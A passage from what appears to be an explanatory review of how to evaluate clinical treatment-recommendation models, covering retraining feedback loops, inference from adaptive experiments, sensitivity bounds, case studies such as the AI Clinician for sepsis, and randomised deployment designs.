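The way a system presents its predictions can also affect prescribing. In *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency* (Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues, 2026), 22 physicians chose an antidepressant for each of three imaginary patients before and after seeing predictions. They changed their first choice in 33.3% of cases when they could set the importance of remission and each side effect themselves, 26.3% when they saw only the probabilities, and 15.8% when experts had fixed the weights. With fewer than 20 usable cases for each format, these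 differences could easily be due to chance. If they are real, redesigning the screen would change the propensities even if the model stayed the same.

With every format, physicians over-reported how often they had changed their selections. With probabilities alone, 54.5% said they had done so, about twice the observed rate. A clinic that wants to know which choices its system changed should therefore record them before and after the recommendation instead of asking clinicians afterwards.

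### The conditions in three kinds of data

Gutman and colleagues advise developers to define a single decision at a specific moment, because a confounder has to influence the clinician's choice, and only information available at that moment can do so. In a deployed system, that moment is when the recommendation appears, so the possible confounders include everything the clinician has seen or heard by then. The table compares how well each kind of data meets the conditions for evaluating a rule.

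| Condition | Single randomised trial | Pooled trials | Deployment log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The protocol specifies each treatment | Doses, visits and outcome scales may differ between trials | Recommendations may also change doses, follow-up or patients' expectations |
| Unconfoundedness | Randomisation guarantees it for the assigned treatment | Randomisation guarantees it only within each trial | Fails if clinicians override for unrecorded reasons related to the outcome |
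| Can the data reveal confounding? | No need, if randomisation worked | Partly, where trials share a treatment | No, not from the log alone |
| Overlap | Guaranteed for the treatments compared and the patients admitted | May exist only across trials | Shrinks as adherence rises |
| Propensities | Known | Known within each trial | Estimated, and may vary with the clinician, the date and the screen design |
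| Population | Patients the trial admitted | A mixture that depends on the trials' sizes | Patients the system serves |

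## Retraining a model on records it has shaped

Developers often update a deployed model by retraining it on its own log. The outcomes of patients treated in spring then change what the system recommends in summer, and so which drugs the summer patients receive. Many standard methods require the records to be independent of one another, but these are not, because the propensities depend on earlier patients' outcomes.

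### A warning system that stops warning

Boeken and colleagues show what can go wrong with an example of a model that predicts risk. Each patient has one recorded characteristic, X, spread evenly between 0 and 1. If nobody intervenes, the patient's risk of a bad outcome is

σ(X − ½) = 1 / (1 + e^−(X − ½)),

which rises from 38% at X = 0 to 62% at X = 1. When the model predicts a risk above 50%, staff act on the warning and always prevent the outcome.

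| Period | Model in use | Patients who trigger a warning | Outcome rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | 0.50 |
| 2 | Trained on period 1 | Those with X above ½ | 0.22 |
| 3 | Retrained on period 2 | None | 0.50 |

In period 1, the risk averages 0.50. The model trained on period 1's records learns the true risks, so in period 2 it warns about every patient with X above ½, and staff prevent all of their bad outcomes. The remaining bad outcomes all occur in the other half of the patients. The overall outcome rate is therefore the integral of σ(x − ½) from 0 to ½, or ln 2 − ln(1 + e^−½) ≈ 0.22.

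The developer then retrains the model on period 2. In those records, nobody with X above ½ had a bad outcome, so the new model predicts zero risk for these patients. It predicts a risk between 38% and 50% for everyone else. No prediction exceeds the threshold, so the warnings stop and the outcome rate returns to 0.50. Boeken and colleagues use "retraining effect" to mean the change in the average outcome when the new model replaces the old one. Here it is an increase of 0.28. Retraining on period 3 would bring back the model used in period 2, and the clinic would alternate between the two.

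An ordinary accuracy check would not catch the mistake. The retrained model correctly predicts how patients fare while the old model is warning staff about them, but staff need to know how patients would fare if nobody acted. For a patient with X = 0.9, the risk is zero with the old model's warnings and 60% if nobody acts. Adding the older records might not help. If the developer trained on equal numbers of patients from periods 1 and 2, the apparent risk above X = ½ would be half the true risk, at most 31%, and the model would still issue no warnings.

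*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) uses EuroSCORE2, a cardiac risk score, as an example. If researchers refitted the score to current patients, it would estimate their risk after doctors had seen the existing score and possibly acted on it. The paper argues that updating such a model safely requires recent data from patients treated without the model.

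Boeken's example is what Fybish and Susnjak call a self-negating loop, because acting on the prediction prevents the outcome. The earlier example of withdrawn life-saving treatment is a self-fulfilling loop, in which acting on the prediction causes the outcome. The deaths would enter the next training set as evidence that the model was right.

Retraining can settle instead of swinging back and forth. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, summarises earlier results showing that if a model has only a small influence on the data, repeated retraining reaches a fixed point, where retraining no longer changes the model. Hardt's own analysis covers stronger influence and assumes that some part of what the model predicts, such as an item's intrinsic quality, doesn't depend on the model.

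But a model can settle on the wrong treatment. Suppose drug A has a true remission rate of 50% and drug B has one of 55%. Each clinic tries both drugs on 50 patients, and its model then recommends whichever did better. A will do better by chance in about three clinics in ten. If clinicians there follow every recommendation, nobody receives B again, so retraining can't correct the low estimate of B unless A's average falls below it and the model starts recommending B. A clinic that overestimates B keeps giving it, so new results correct the estimate.

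### Averages from records like these

The same asymmetry biases plain averages. Suppose a drug works half the time, and a doctor gives it to a second patient only if the first recovers.

| First patient | Second patient | Probability | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't recover | Doesn't receive the drug | ½ | 0% |
| Recovers | Doesn't recover | ¼ | 50% |
| Recovers | Recovers | ¼ | 100% |

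The expected observed rate is ¼ × 50% + ¼ × 100% = 37.5%. The second patient tends to pull the average back towards 50% after a lucky start, but after an unlucky start there is no second patient and the average stays at zero. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that averages are too low for this reason under many common algorithms that favour treatments with good results so far.

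A developer can't simply adjust every average upwards, because the net bias can be upward or downward. Suppose the doctor tests two such drugs separately and reports only the one with the higher observed rate. That reported rate averages 59.4%, although each drug's observed rate still averages 37.5%. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that giving a treatment more often after good results biases its average downwards, while stopping at a favourable moment or selecting the treatment with the highest average biases it upwards.

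### Weighting by the probabilities in force at the time

In an adaptive experiment, researchers change the treatment probabilities as outcomes arrive, usually to give more patients the treatments that seem to work. The algorithms that do this are called bandits, after the slot machines in the original version of the problem. Many of them assign treatments at random, with probabilities that the software can store. The analyst can then use the inverse-propensity estimator with the propensity that applied when each patient arrived:

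V̂(π) = (1/T) Σ 1{Aₜ = π(Xₜ)} Yₜ / eₜ(Aₜ|Xₜ),

where T is the number of patients and eₜ is the propensity for patient t.

This estimator is unbiased. Once all earlier outcomes are known, a patient's propensities are fixed numbers, so the earlier proof applies and the patient's term has an expected value of V(π). This is true whatever the earlier outcomes were, so the term's expected value is still V(π) when averaged over all of them, and so is that of the mean of the T terms. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, point out that the argument depends on dividing by T, which is fixed in advance. A plain average divides by the number of patients who received the treatment, which depends on their outcomes.

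Suppose the doctor in the example gives the drug to the second patient with probability 0.8 after a success and 0.2 after a failure. The plain average has an expected value of 42.5%. The weighted estimate averages 75% if the first patient recovers and 25% otherwise, which gives the correct 50% overall. In the original version, the second patient never received the drug after a failure, so there was no drug outcome to weight in that case. The weighted estimate would then have an expected value of 37.5%, the same as the plain average in that version.

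Adaptive data also restrict the doubly robust estimator. Lee and Ma (2024), in *Off-policy estimation with adaptively collected data*, explain that analysts can't use ordinary cross-fitting, because it relies on independent records. In an adaptive log, later patients' treatments carry information about earlier patients' outcomes. The analyst instead predicts each patient's outcome with a model fitted only to earlier patients, and updates the model as the records accumulate. Lee and Ma prove that with n patients and known propensities, the estimator's mean squared error is at most

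(1/n) × (v² + the average weighted squared error of the successive outcome models),

where v²/n is the variance that a perfect outcome model would give. The weights make errors more costly for treatments with small propensities. The bound holds for any sample size, whereas most earlier results described only what happens as the sample grows.

### Why the usual confidence intervals can fail

An unbiased estimate can still have a misleading confidence interval. Hadad and colleagues describe a trial of two equally good treatments in which coin flips decide which treatment each patient in the first half gets. In the second half, 90% of patients get whichever treatment has done better so far.

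If outcomes have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, each weighted term for a treatment has a variance of one over its propensity. This variance is 2 in the first half of the trial. In the second half, it is 1.11 if the treatment is ahead and 10 if it is behind. Averaged over the whole trial, the variance per term is 1.56 for a treatment that was ahead and 6 for one that was behind, so the standard error is about twice as large for the treatment that was behind. Over many repetitions, the estimates follow a mixture of a narrow and a wide distribution, which doesn't have the normal shape that an interval of ±1.96 standard errors assumes.

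Dividing each estimate by its own standard error removes most of the problem in this two-stage trial. It did not do so in the simulations by Hadad and colleagues in which the probabilities kept changing and three treatments were equally good. When treatments are equally good, the algorithm may settle on one early by chance or keep switching, so even a very long experiment may not resemble the average one.

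### Adaptive weighting

Hadad and colleagues repair the intervals with a second set of weights, hₜ, applied to the doubly robust scores φₜ:

V̂ = Σ hₜφₜ / Σ hₜ.

The simplest choice is hₜ = √(eₜ/T), where eₜ is the propensity of the treatment being evaluated. A score's variance is roughly proportional to 1/eₜ, so multiplying the score by hₜ makes every patient contribute about the same variance. In the two-stage trial, patients who receive the trailing treatment in the second half have an inverse-propensity weight of 10. Multiplying by √0.1 reduces that weight to 3.2, and multiplying by √0.5 reduces the first-half weight of 2 to 1.4. The total variance of the weighted scores is then the same whichever treatment is ahead, and in large samples the estimate divided by its standard error follows a normal distribution.

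Adaptive weighting introduces a small bias because the sum of the hₜ depends on earlier outcomes. This bias disappears as the sample grows, whereas clipping can leave a permanent bias. Adaptive weighting can count some patients less because Hadad and colleagues assume that all patients come from the same population, so early and late scores estimate the same value.

The method also requires known propensities. They may approach zero, but only slowly enough to stay above a constant times t^(−α) for some α below 1. If an algorithm stops assigning a treatment after a few patients, no estimator can recover the treatment's value, however long the experiment runs.

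In simulations with up to 100,000 patients and three treatments, the adaptively weighted intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, even when the worst treatment had only about 50 patients. Ordinary intervals around plain averages missed the true value far too often when the treatments were equally good or nearly so. But the plain averages often had smaller errors than the weighted estimates, especially when the treatments differed a lot, so adaptive weighting is mainly valuable for its intervals.

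Another solution is a confidence sequence, a set of intervals that remain valid however often the analyst checks the results and whenever the experiment stops. These intervals tend to be wider than adaptively weighted intervals, which are valid only at a sample size chosen in advance. *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* (Bibaut and Kallus, 2024) reviews both approaches, along with methods that work out the non-normal distribution directly.

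### Learning a rule from an adaptive experiment

The methods above evaluate a treatment or rule chosen in advance. Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, estimate how much the best rule in a chosen class would gain over a baseline when the rule must be learned from the same experiment. They learn a rule from the patients so far, score it on the next group, add that group to the training data and repeat, so each rule is scored only on patients whose data weren't used to learn it. They give less weight to scores with a higher expected variance.

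Their proof assumes a stable population, recorded probabilities, and a minimum propensity that falls in proportion to t^(−α), again with α below 1. They tested it on simulated experiments with 2,000 to 15,000 people, in which many different rules were equally good. When α was 0.25 or less, the 95% intervals contained the true gain about 95% of the time. At α = 0.5, they did so only 77% to 82% of the time. By the 10,000th person, an experiment with α = 0.5 assigns treatment at random only 1% of the time, compared with 10% when α = 0.25. When they learned and scored a rule on the same people, the intervals contained the true gain only 51% to 66% of the time.

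Whitehouse and colleagues also reanalysed an adaptive experiment that offered job-search help to Syrian refugees and Jordanian citizens. The 3,709 people in the released data received a cash transfer, interview advice, a planning programme or a control package, each with a probability of at least 5%.

| Gain in employment after two months, in percentage points | Whitehouse and colleagues | Original study's Bayesian method |
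|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.1 (−1.5 to 5.7) | 4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Syrians | 7.1 (1.3 to 13.0) | 8.3 (4.1 to 12.6) |
| Jordanians | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.6) | 1.8 (−0.9 to 4.7) |

The result for Syrians is weaker support for personalising the help than they take it to be. They estimated gains for these three groups at three dates, and only one of the nine intervals excludes zero. The gains are also measured against giving everyone the control package, so they include whatever people would get from the best single programme. The learned rule assigned cash to many kinds of participant at two months, and giving every Syrian cash might achieve much of the improvement.

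### Algorithms that leave nothing to chance

Some adaptive algorithms don't randomise. UCB1, for example, scores each treatment by its average outcome so far plus a bonus that is larger for treatments with fewer patients, and always picks the treatment with the highest score. Every propensity is therefore zero or one, so inverse-propensity weighting doesn't apply.

Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculate how far plain averages from such algorithms fall below the truth. Under UCB1, when two or more treatments tie for best, the ratio of their bias to the standard error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(log T), where T is the number of patients. Going from a thousand patients to a million would reduce that ratio by just 29%. The bias matters much less for a treatment that is clearly worse than the best, or is the only best one. Wang and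 colleagues suggest using their formula to correct the averages, and show that exploring more reduces the bias but gives more patients inferior treatments.

When a system keeps learning, a further question is how well the whole learning process performs. Evaluating the latest version doesn't measure this, because the process would have produced different versions if earlier patients had fared differently. Praharaj, Chang and Khamaru (2026), in *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference*, fit a simulator of patients and outcomes to the log and run the learning algorithm inside it many times. Their intervals include the uncertainty in the simulator's estimated parameters, and were accurate in tests where standard off-policy methods failed. The simulator must still correctly describe how outcomes depend on treatment, so hidden confounding in the log would carry over into it.

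### Ordinary retraining

A clinic that retrains its model usually has no record of the probabilities these methods need. The software does not randomize its recommendations, and nobody knows the probability of an override.

If the log shows which version of the model each patient's clinician saw, an analyst can estimate propensities separately for each version. This accounts for changes between versions but not for confounding by overrides, which retraining can build into the next model. In the earlier example of robust and frail patients, two equally good drugs appeared to differ by 19 percentage points. Retraining on that log would push the model toward recommending A because of this false difference.

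Aifred's antidepressant model would be especially hard to improve this way, because it ranked escitalopram first for 98% of test patients. If clinics used it for 1,000 new patients and clinicians followed the top recommendation 70% of the time, nearly 700 patients would receive escitalopram. The other 300 or so would be divided among nine treatments, about 34 patients each, and for most of them a clinician would have decided against escitalopram. The clinical trial by Benrimoh and colleagues doesn't supply the missing probabilities, because it left the choice of drug to clinicians.

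To retrain the model safely on such records, Aifred would need to know which version of the model each clinician used, which ranking they saw, what they prescribed, and everything about the patient that influenced both that choice and the outcome. The last item is the hardest to collect. Alternatively, Aifred could randomise some of the treatments or recommendations and record the probabilities used. It would also have to keep the new records distinguishable from those of the original 22 studies, because nobody assigned patients at random to the studies or the clinics.

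## What unrandomised deployment records can still show

A clinic that hasn't randomised anything can still learn something from its log, but how much depends on what it is willing to assume.

### Worst-case bounds

The most cautious analysis assumes nothing about why clinicians override the system. In the example of robust and frail patients, clinicians gave the recommended drug to 700 of 1,000 patients, and 320 of the 700 recovered. Nobody knows how the other 300 would have fared on it. If none of them had recovered, the AI-alone value would be 320/1,000, or 32%. If all of them had, it would be 620/1,000, or 62%. Apart from sampling error, the true value must lie in that range, however the clinicians chose their overrides. (It was 40%.)

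*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) credits Manski (1990) with applying such bounds to causal questions. Cochran (1953) had tried the idea on surveys with missing data, but abandoned it because the results were often very conservative.

The range for the rule in use is as wide as the override rate, so it would span only five points with 95% adherence. The range for a new version of the model is wider. In the earlier log of 10,000 patients with 95% adherence, the new version changed the recommendation for 2,000. Only 7,700 patients received the treatment that the new version would choose, so the range for its value spans 23 points.

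Comparing two drugs is harder still. In the override example, 80 of the 300 patients on drug B recovered, so if everyone had taken B, anywhere from 8% to 78% could have recovered. Drug A could therefore be up to 46 points worse than B or up to 54 points better. With two treatments and a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so no log can show which drug is better without further assumptions.

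Wide bounds can still refute a claim. If the developer had predicted 70% remission when every recommendation is followed, this log would contradict the prediction, however strong the confounding. Taufiq develops such bounds for sequences of decisions and uses them to find where "digital twins" (computer simulations of real systems such as patients) make wrong predictions.

Where overlap fails, a mild assumption can narrow the range of possible outcomes. Suppose no patient over 69 received drug B, and half of the 69-year-olds who received it went into remission. If the remission rate on drug B can change by at most one percentage point per year of age, it must be between 44% and 56% for 75-year-olds. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) uses a smoothness limit like this one. Its intervals are much narrower than the worst-case ones when the limit is strict, and widen towards them as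 the limit is relaxed. The assumption fails if the drug's effect changes abruptly, for instance at an age when another illness becomes common. It also doesn't correct for hidden confounding.

### Limiting the influence of hidden information

Sensitivity analysis takes a middle course between assuming nothing and assuming unconfoundedness. The analyst supposes that hidden information affected clinicians' choices, but only up to a stated limit. A common version, the marginal sensitivity model of Tan (2006), sets the limit on the odds of treatment, meaning the probability of receiving it divided by the probability of not receiving it:

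1/Γ ≤ [e(x,u) / (1 − e(x,u))] / [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Γ.

Here e(x) is the propensity calculated from the recorded characteristics, and e(x,u) is the propensity calculated from those characteristics and the hidden information u. Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding.

The limit on the odds also limits each patient's true weight, which must lie between 1 + (1/e − 1)/Γ and 1 + (1/e − 1)Γ, where e is the recorded propensity. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) gives the same limits, scaled so that the average weight is 1. In the override example, the recorded propensity of A is 0.7, so the ordinary weight is 1.43. With Γ = 2, each patient's weight can be anything from 1.21 to 1.86, provided that the 700 weights add up to 1,000. The lowest possible value is 38.9%, which the analyst finds by giving the smallest weight to the 320 patients who recovered. The highest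 is 53.9%, found by giving the smallest weight to the 380 who didn't recover and the remaining weight to those who did.

| Γ | AI-alone value | A's lead over B, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.7% | 19.0 |
| 1.5 | 41.1% to 51.1% | 5.1 to 30.7 |
| 2 | 38.9% to 53.9% | −6.5 to 36.5 |
| 3.86 | 35.6% to 57.8% | −29.1 to 44.9 |
| No limit | 32% to 62% | −46 to 54 |

The true propensities were 0.9 for robust patients and 0.5 for frail ones, or odds of 9 and 1. The recorded odds were 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Since 9 is 3.86 times 2.33, Γ must reach about 3.9 to cover the true propensities. The range for the AI-alone value includes the true 40% at a Γ of only about 1.7, because the bounds allow for hidden information that predicts recovery far better than frailty does. The range for A's lead first includes zero at the same Γ. A report on this log should therefore state that A's 19-point lead could vanish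 if hidden information changed the odds of treatment by a factor of 1.7.

When a rule recommends different drugs to different patients, the analyst finds bounds on the outcome for each kind of patient under the drug the rule would choose, then averages those bounds across patients. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) proves that this gives the tightest range the model allows.

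Γ is hard to choose because the log doesn't contain the hidden information. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) describes setting it from prior beliefs or by comparison with recorded characteristics. If leaving age out of the propensity model changes nobody's odds of treatment by more than a factor of 1.5, the analyst might assume that nothing hidden matters more than age. That assumption could easily be wrong in a deployment log, since clinicians override the system partly because of information it doesn't record. The paper also describes a method for data with an instrumental variable, which affects treatment but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. The analyst uses the instrument to compute separate bounds, then picks the smallest Γ at which the sensitivity model's lower bound is no higher than the instrument's.

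Gutman and colleagues suggest that the system can decline to make a recommendation when the range for a patient's treatment effect includes both benefit and harm. With Γ = 2, it would decline in the override example.

Medical papers often report an E-value instead. This is the smallest risk ratio that an unrecorded factor would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away an estimated effect. A large E-value can be falsely reassuring. In the Korean stroke registry, Rhee obtained an apparent improvement over doctors with an approximate E-value of 18. When Rhee removed the part of the outcome score predicted by the patient's condition on admission, the improvement shrank to a quarter of its size and was no longer significant. The same adjustment to disability scores at one year turned a gain of 0.0133 into a loss of 0.0004. The choice of treatment rule cannot affect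 a patient's condition on admission, so the adjustment should barely have changed a sound comparison between rules. The original estimates had apparently not adjusted fully for recorded severity, and an E-value covers only unrecorded factors.

### Recovering the deployment effect

Bounds on the AI-alone value don't give the deployment effect. The three clinics described earlier had identical logs but deployment effects of −5, 0 and +5 points. This illustrates the proof by Boeken and colleagues that, under their causal model alone, a log can't determine the effect. The proof also shows that records from before the launch can't predict it.

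Their solution is to measure a domain pivot on both sides. If X is the recorded characteristics and Z is the other variables in the pivot, such as treatment and frailty, then

deployment effect = E[Y | in use] − E[ E[Y | X, Z, in use] | not in use].

The inner average comes from the log, and the outer one from the treatments clinicians intend before they see the recommendation. In the clinic where the system did harm, clinicians intend A for robust patients and B for frail ones. If the log records frailty, it shows remission rates of 60% for robust patients on A and 40% for frail patients on B. Half the patients are robust and half are frail, so the overall remission rate without the system would be 50%. With the system it is 45%, which gives the correct effect of −5 points.

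Clinics can use the same method before launch. Boeken and colleagues suggest showing the prediction to one doctor and recording what that doctor would prescribe, while a second doctor who hasn't seen the prediction treats the patient.

They also prove that if nobody can observe outcomes on the other side, the method works only if, given X and Z, the outcome is unrelated to whether the system is in use. This condition would fail if the software also prompted extra follow-up calls and Z left them out. No data can test the condition before launch. Intended treatments may also differ from real ones. A clinician who knows that advice is about to appear might give the first entry little thought, which would make care without the system look worse than it is.

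### Variation that nobody planned

Sometimes chance or administrative convenience changes who receives a recommendation, or who follows one. Analysts can use this variation without assuming unconfoundedness, but each kind requires its own assumption instead.

**Thresholds.** Suppose software recommends a second drug when a patient's depression score reaches 20. Patients scoring 19 and 20 are nearly alike, but 30% of those scoring 19 receive the second drug, compared with 80% of those scoring 20. If remission is 43% at a score of 19 and 48% at 20, the recommendation raises remission by about five percentage points. If it does so only by changing who takes the drug, and never deters anyone from taking it, then the drug raises remission by 5/0.5, or ten, percentage points among patients whose treatment the recommendation changed. The comparison assumes that nothing else that affects recovery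 changes abruptly at the cutoff. This assumption fails if staff raise the scores of patients they want to treat, or if a score of 20 also entitles patients to weekly visits. The estimate applies only to patients near the cutoff. For a model that ranks drugs, these are patients whose top two drugs have nearly equal predicted outcomes.

If patients see whichever clinician is free, a clinician who follows 90% of recommendations and one who follows 50% should have similar patients. The analyst can then compare all of one clinician's patients with all of the other's, whichever treatment they received. With two equally good drugs and equal numbers of robust and frail patients, 40% recover under both clinicians, so this comparison avoids the false 19-point gap.

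The assumptions are that patients don't differ systematically between the clinicians, and that the clinicians differ in no other way that affects recovery. Small violations matter because the analyst divides the difference in recovery by the difference in adherence, which magnifies any error. If 60% of the more adherent clinician's patients were robust, 44% of that clinician's patients would recover. Dividing the four-point gap in recovery by 0.4, the difference in adherence, would give the recommended drug a false advantage of ten points.

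If remission was 40% in the year before launch and 48% in the year after, a simple before-and-after comparison puts the deployment effect at eight percentage points. Under Boeken's model, outcomes from both periods are enough to determine the effect, but the model assumes that the launch is unrelated to the kind of patients who arrive in each period. The comparison also requires that nothing else affecting recovery changed. The estimate would be too high if the clinic hired more nurses in the second year, or if it adopted the system after an unusually bad year and remission would have risen anyway.

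**Staged roll-outs.** A second clinic that hasn't yet received the system can show how much remission changed for other reasons. If its remission rate rose from 38% to 43% over the same period, subtracting those five points from the first clinic's rise leaves a deployment effect of three points. This assumes the two clinics would otherwise have improved equally. The assumption fails if managers launched the system first where they had just hired staff. Several years of earlier data would show whether the clinics had been improving in parallel, but not whether they would have continued to.

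### Antidepressants in Taiwan

Researchers have also evaluated learned rules on ordinary clinical records, in which no system had influenced the treatments. In *Validation of Machine Learning-Based Individualized Treatment for Depressive Disorder*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2021) used insurance claims from 745,356 Taiwanese patients. They trained a separate model for each of 16 antidepressants on 80% of the patients. The rule chose the drug with the lowest predicted risk of treatment failure within a year, where failure meant a psychiatric or self-harm admission, a psychiatric emergency visit, or a change of treatment.

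On the other 20% of patients, they imitated a randomised trial by placing patients in an arm if the drug they had received matched the one that arm would have assigned. The hazard ratios compare the rate of treatment failure under the rule with the rate in each control arm.

| Control arm | First treatment | Later treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Usual treatment | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Random choice, in the proportions doctors prescribed | 0.86 | 0.85 |
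| Random choice, in the proportions the rule recommended | 0.92 | 0.87 |

The study's headline figure of 8% to 18% fewer failures comes from these. The last row is the most relevant to personalising, because both arms use each drug equally often. In that row, the reduction for first treatments falls from 16% to 8%, which means much of the apparent benefit came from favouring certain drugs overall. The study had no arm that gave everyone the best single drug.

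The outcome is also a weak measure of recovery. In the training data, 26.6% of first treatments failed, and 25.1% involved a change of treatment. Wu and colleagues didn't count stopping treatment as failure, since patients often stop because they feel better. But a patient who gave up on a drug and never came back would also count as a success.

The claims data didn't include symptom severity or patients' preferences, and doctors may have considered both when choosing a drug. If we treat the hazard ratio of 0.92 as a risk ratio, its E-value is about 1.4, so an unmeasured factor with fairly modest links to both drug choice and outcome could explain the whole difference. Wu and colleagues say their results show associations rather than causal effects, and they call for prospective trials.

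### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors disagree about how much fluid to give and when to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning, which learns a series of decisions that maximises total reward. It sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and treatments into 25 dose combinations, with a decision every four hours. Survival scored +100 and death −100. On records from 128 other hospitals, it estimated a median value of 84.5 for the learned rule and 56.9 for the clinicians.

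The estimator was weighted importance sampling, the self-normalised estimator applied to a whole series of decisions. A patient's weight is the product of the weights at every step, so overlap becomes very limited. The records averaged about 14 steps. If clinicians had an even chance of agreeing with the rule at each step, only about one patient in 16,000 would match it at all 14.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that a rule of giving no drugs also scored above the clinicians in most of the 500 models the researchers had built. They argued that the estimator ignored patients for whom the rule and the clinicians disagreed, which could leave hard cases out of the rule's score. They also objected to the four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure can fall and then recover after a doctor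 gives a vasopressor, all within one step, and the record may then show a patient with normal pressure receiving the drug.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the no-drug estimate used only patients who had received no drugs, and that these were the healthiest patients. They said this bias couldn't explain the AI's score, because the AI recommended more vasopressors than clinicians gave. In 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had chosen the AI's preferred treatment more than 5% of the time.

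The reply implies that either unconfoundedness or overlap failed for the no-drug rule. If the 750 states had captured severity, and some patients in every state had gone untreated, weighting would have corrected for the untreated patients' better health. The AI made different choices, so it would not suffer exactly the same bias, but this does not show that its own estimate was sound. Komorowski and colleagues had better grounds for rejecting the critics' attempt to reproduce the system, because it used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. They also stressed that their work was a retrospective proof of concept, nowhere near ready for clinical use.

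Researchers still evaluate sepsis rules on the database used to build the AI Clinician. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports that a system built on a language model had a doubly robust value estimate 0.214 above the clinicians' (interval 0.091 to 0.300). A second estimate, based on an outcome model, was consistent with the first, but neither method can adjust for factors missing from the records.

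### When to start vasopressin

Doctors usually treat septic shock, dangerously low blood pressure caused by sepsis, with norepinephrine first. Vasopressin is a common second drug, but no trial has established when to add it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (*JAMA*, 2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues used reinforcement learning to derive a rule for whether to start vasopressin each hour. They trained it on 3,608 patients in California and tested it on 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals. Under the rule, 87% of the test patients would have received vasopressin, compared with 31% in practice, and they would typically have started it at a lower norepinephrine dose.

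The rule's average reward was an estimated 31 points higher than the clinicians' under weighted importance sampling (interval 15 to 52). In a weighted regression, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when care matched the rule than when it didn't (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 40% of patients would otherwise die, about 35% would die at these lower odds.

The reward is hard to interpret. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review on a critical-care website, death subtracted 20 points and each hour of survival added one. On those two terms, a patient who moves to an ordinary ward after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies after 44. The odds ratio is easier to understand, but it compares care that matched the rule with care that didn't, much like the earlier comparisons of "lucky" and "unlucky" patients. It doesn't estimate what mortality would be if clinicians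 followed the rule for every patient.

There was also little overlap between the rule's recommendations and what clinicians did. Of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and clinicians gave it, only 338 (14%) started in the recommended hour. That is at most 4% of the 8,884 test patients for whom the rule would have started it. The Bottom Line notes that the few matching cases can get very large weights. Kalimouttou and colleagues clipped the weights, and the review raises the question of how many patients this affected.

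The result was no longer significant when the researchers used two-hour steps, changed the weights in the reward, or discounted later outcomes slightly more.

The study examined hidden confounding more carefully than most. Its E-value was 1.46, which means a hidden factor associated with both death and receiving care that matched the rule, each by a risk ratio of 1.46, could explain the result. By the same formula, 1.27 would be enough to make the result non-significant. The records omitted the source of the infection and how soon doctors controlled it, and either could plausibly matter that much. The researchers also tested for an association that shouldn't exist, between following the rule and whether death fell in an odd or even hour. The odds ratio was 1.17 (interval 0.94 to 1.44), which is not significant, but the interval is too wide to rule out a bias as large as the reported benefit.

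A specialist quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* said the study it covers doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes decisions about vasopressin better than clinicians do. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, a comment on a later observational study, attributes outcomes to the severity of shock rather than to arbitrary time cutoffs.

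Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside. One possible reason they give for its apparent benefit is that patients who received vasopressin early may also have received more vigilant care. If so, vigilance is a confounder, and a hospital that adopted the rule would give vasopressin earlier without the extra vigilance.

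## Building randomisation into a deployed system

A clinic needs far fewer assumptions to judge a treatment rule from its log if it randomises some part of the process and records the probabilities. Clinicians may refuse to let treatments be randomised, but the clinic can instead randomise what the software does and leave them free to prescribe as they like. What the clinic can learn from the log depends on what it randomises.

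| What chance decides | What the log identifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each patient's recommendation appears | Deployment effect, if clinicians treat the other patients as they would without the system | AI-alone value, except within bounds |
| Which clinicians or clinics have the system | Deployment effect, including what clinicians learn from the system | AI-alone value, except within bounds |
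| Which recommendation appears | Average outcome in use, for any rule that picks among the recommendations tried | AI-alone value, and the outcome without the system |
| Which treatment the patient gets | AI-alone value of any rule that picks among the treatments tried | How clinicians would respond to recommendations |

### Showing or hiding the recommendation

The simplest design is a coin flip for each patient. The software computes a recommendation for everyone but shows it for only half. The difference in average outcome between the two halves is the deployment effect. Overrides don't bias it, because every patient is counted in the half they were assigned to, whatever treatment they received.

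The three clinics described earlier had identical logs, with 45% remission, but deployment effects of −5, 0 and +5 percentage points. Hiding the recommendation for a random half of patients would distinguish the clinics, even if nobody recorded which patients were frail. Remission in the hidden half would be 50%, 45% and 40% respectively.

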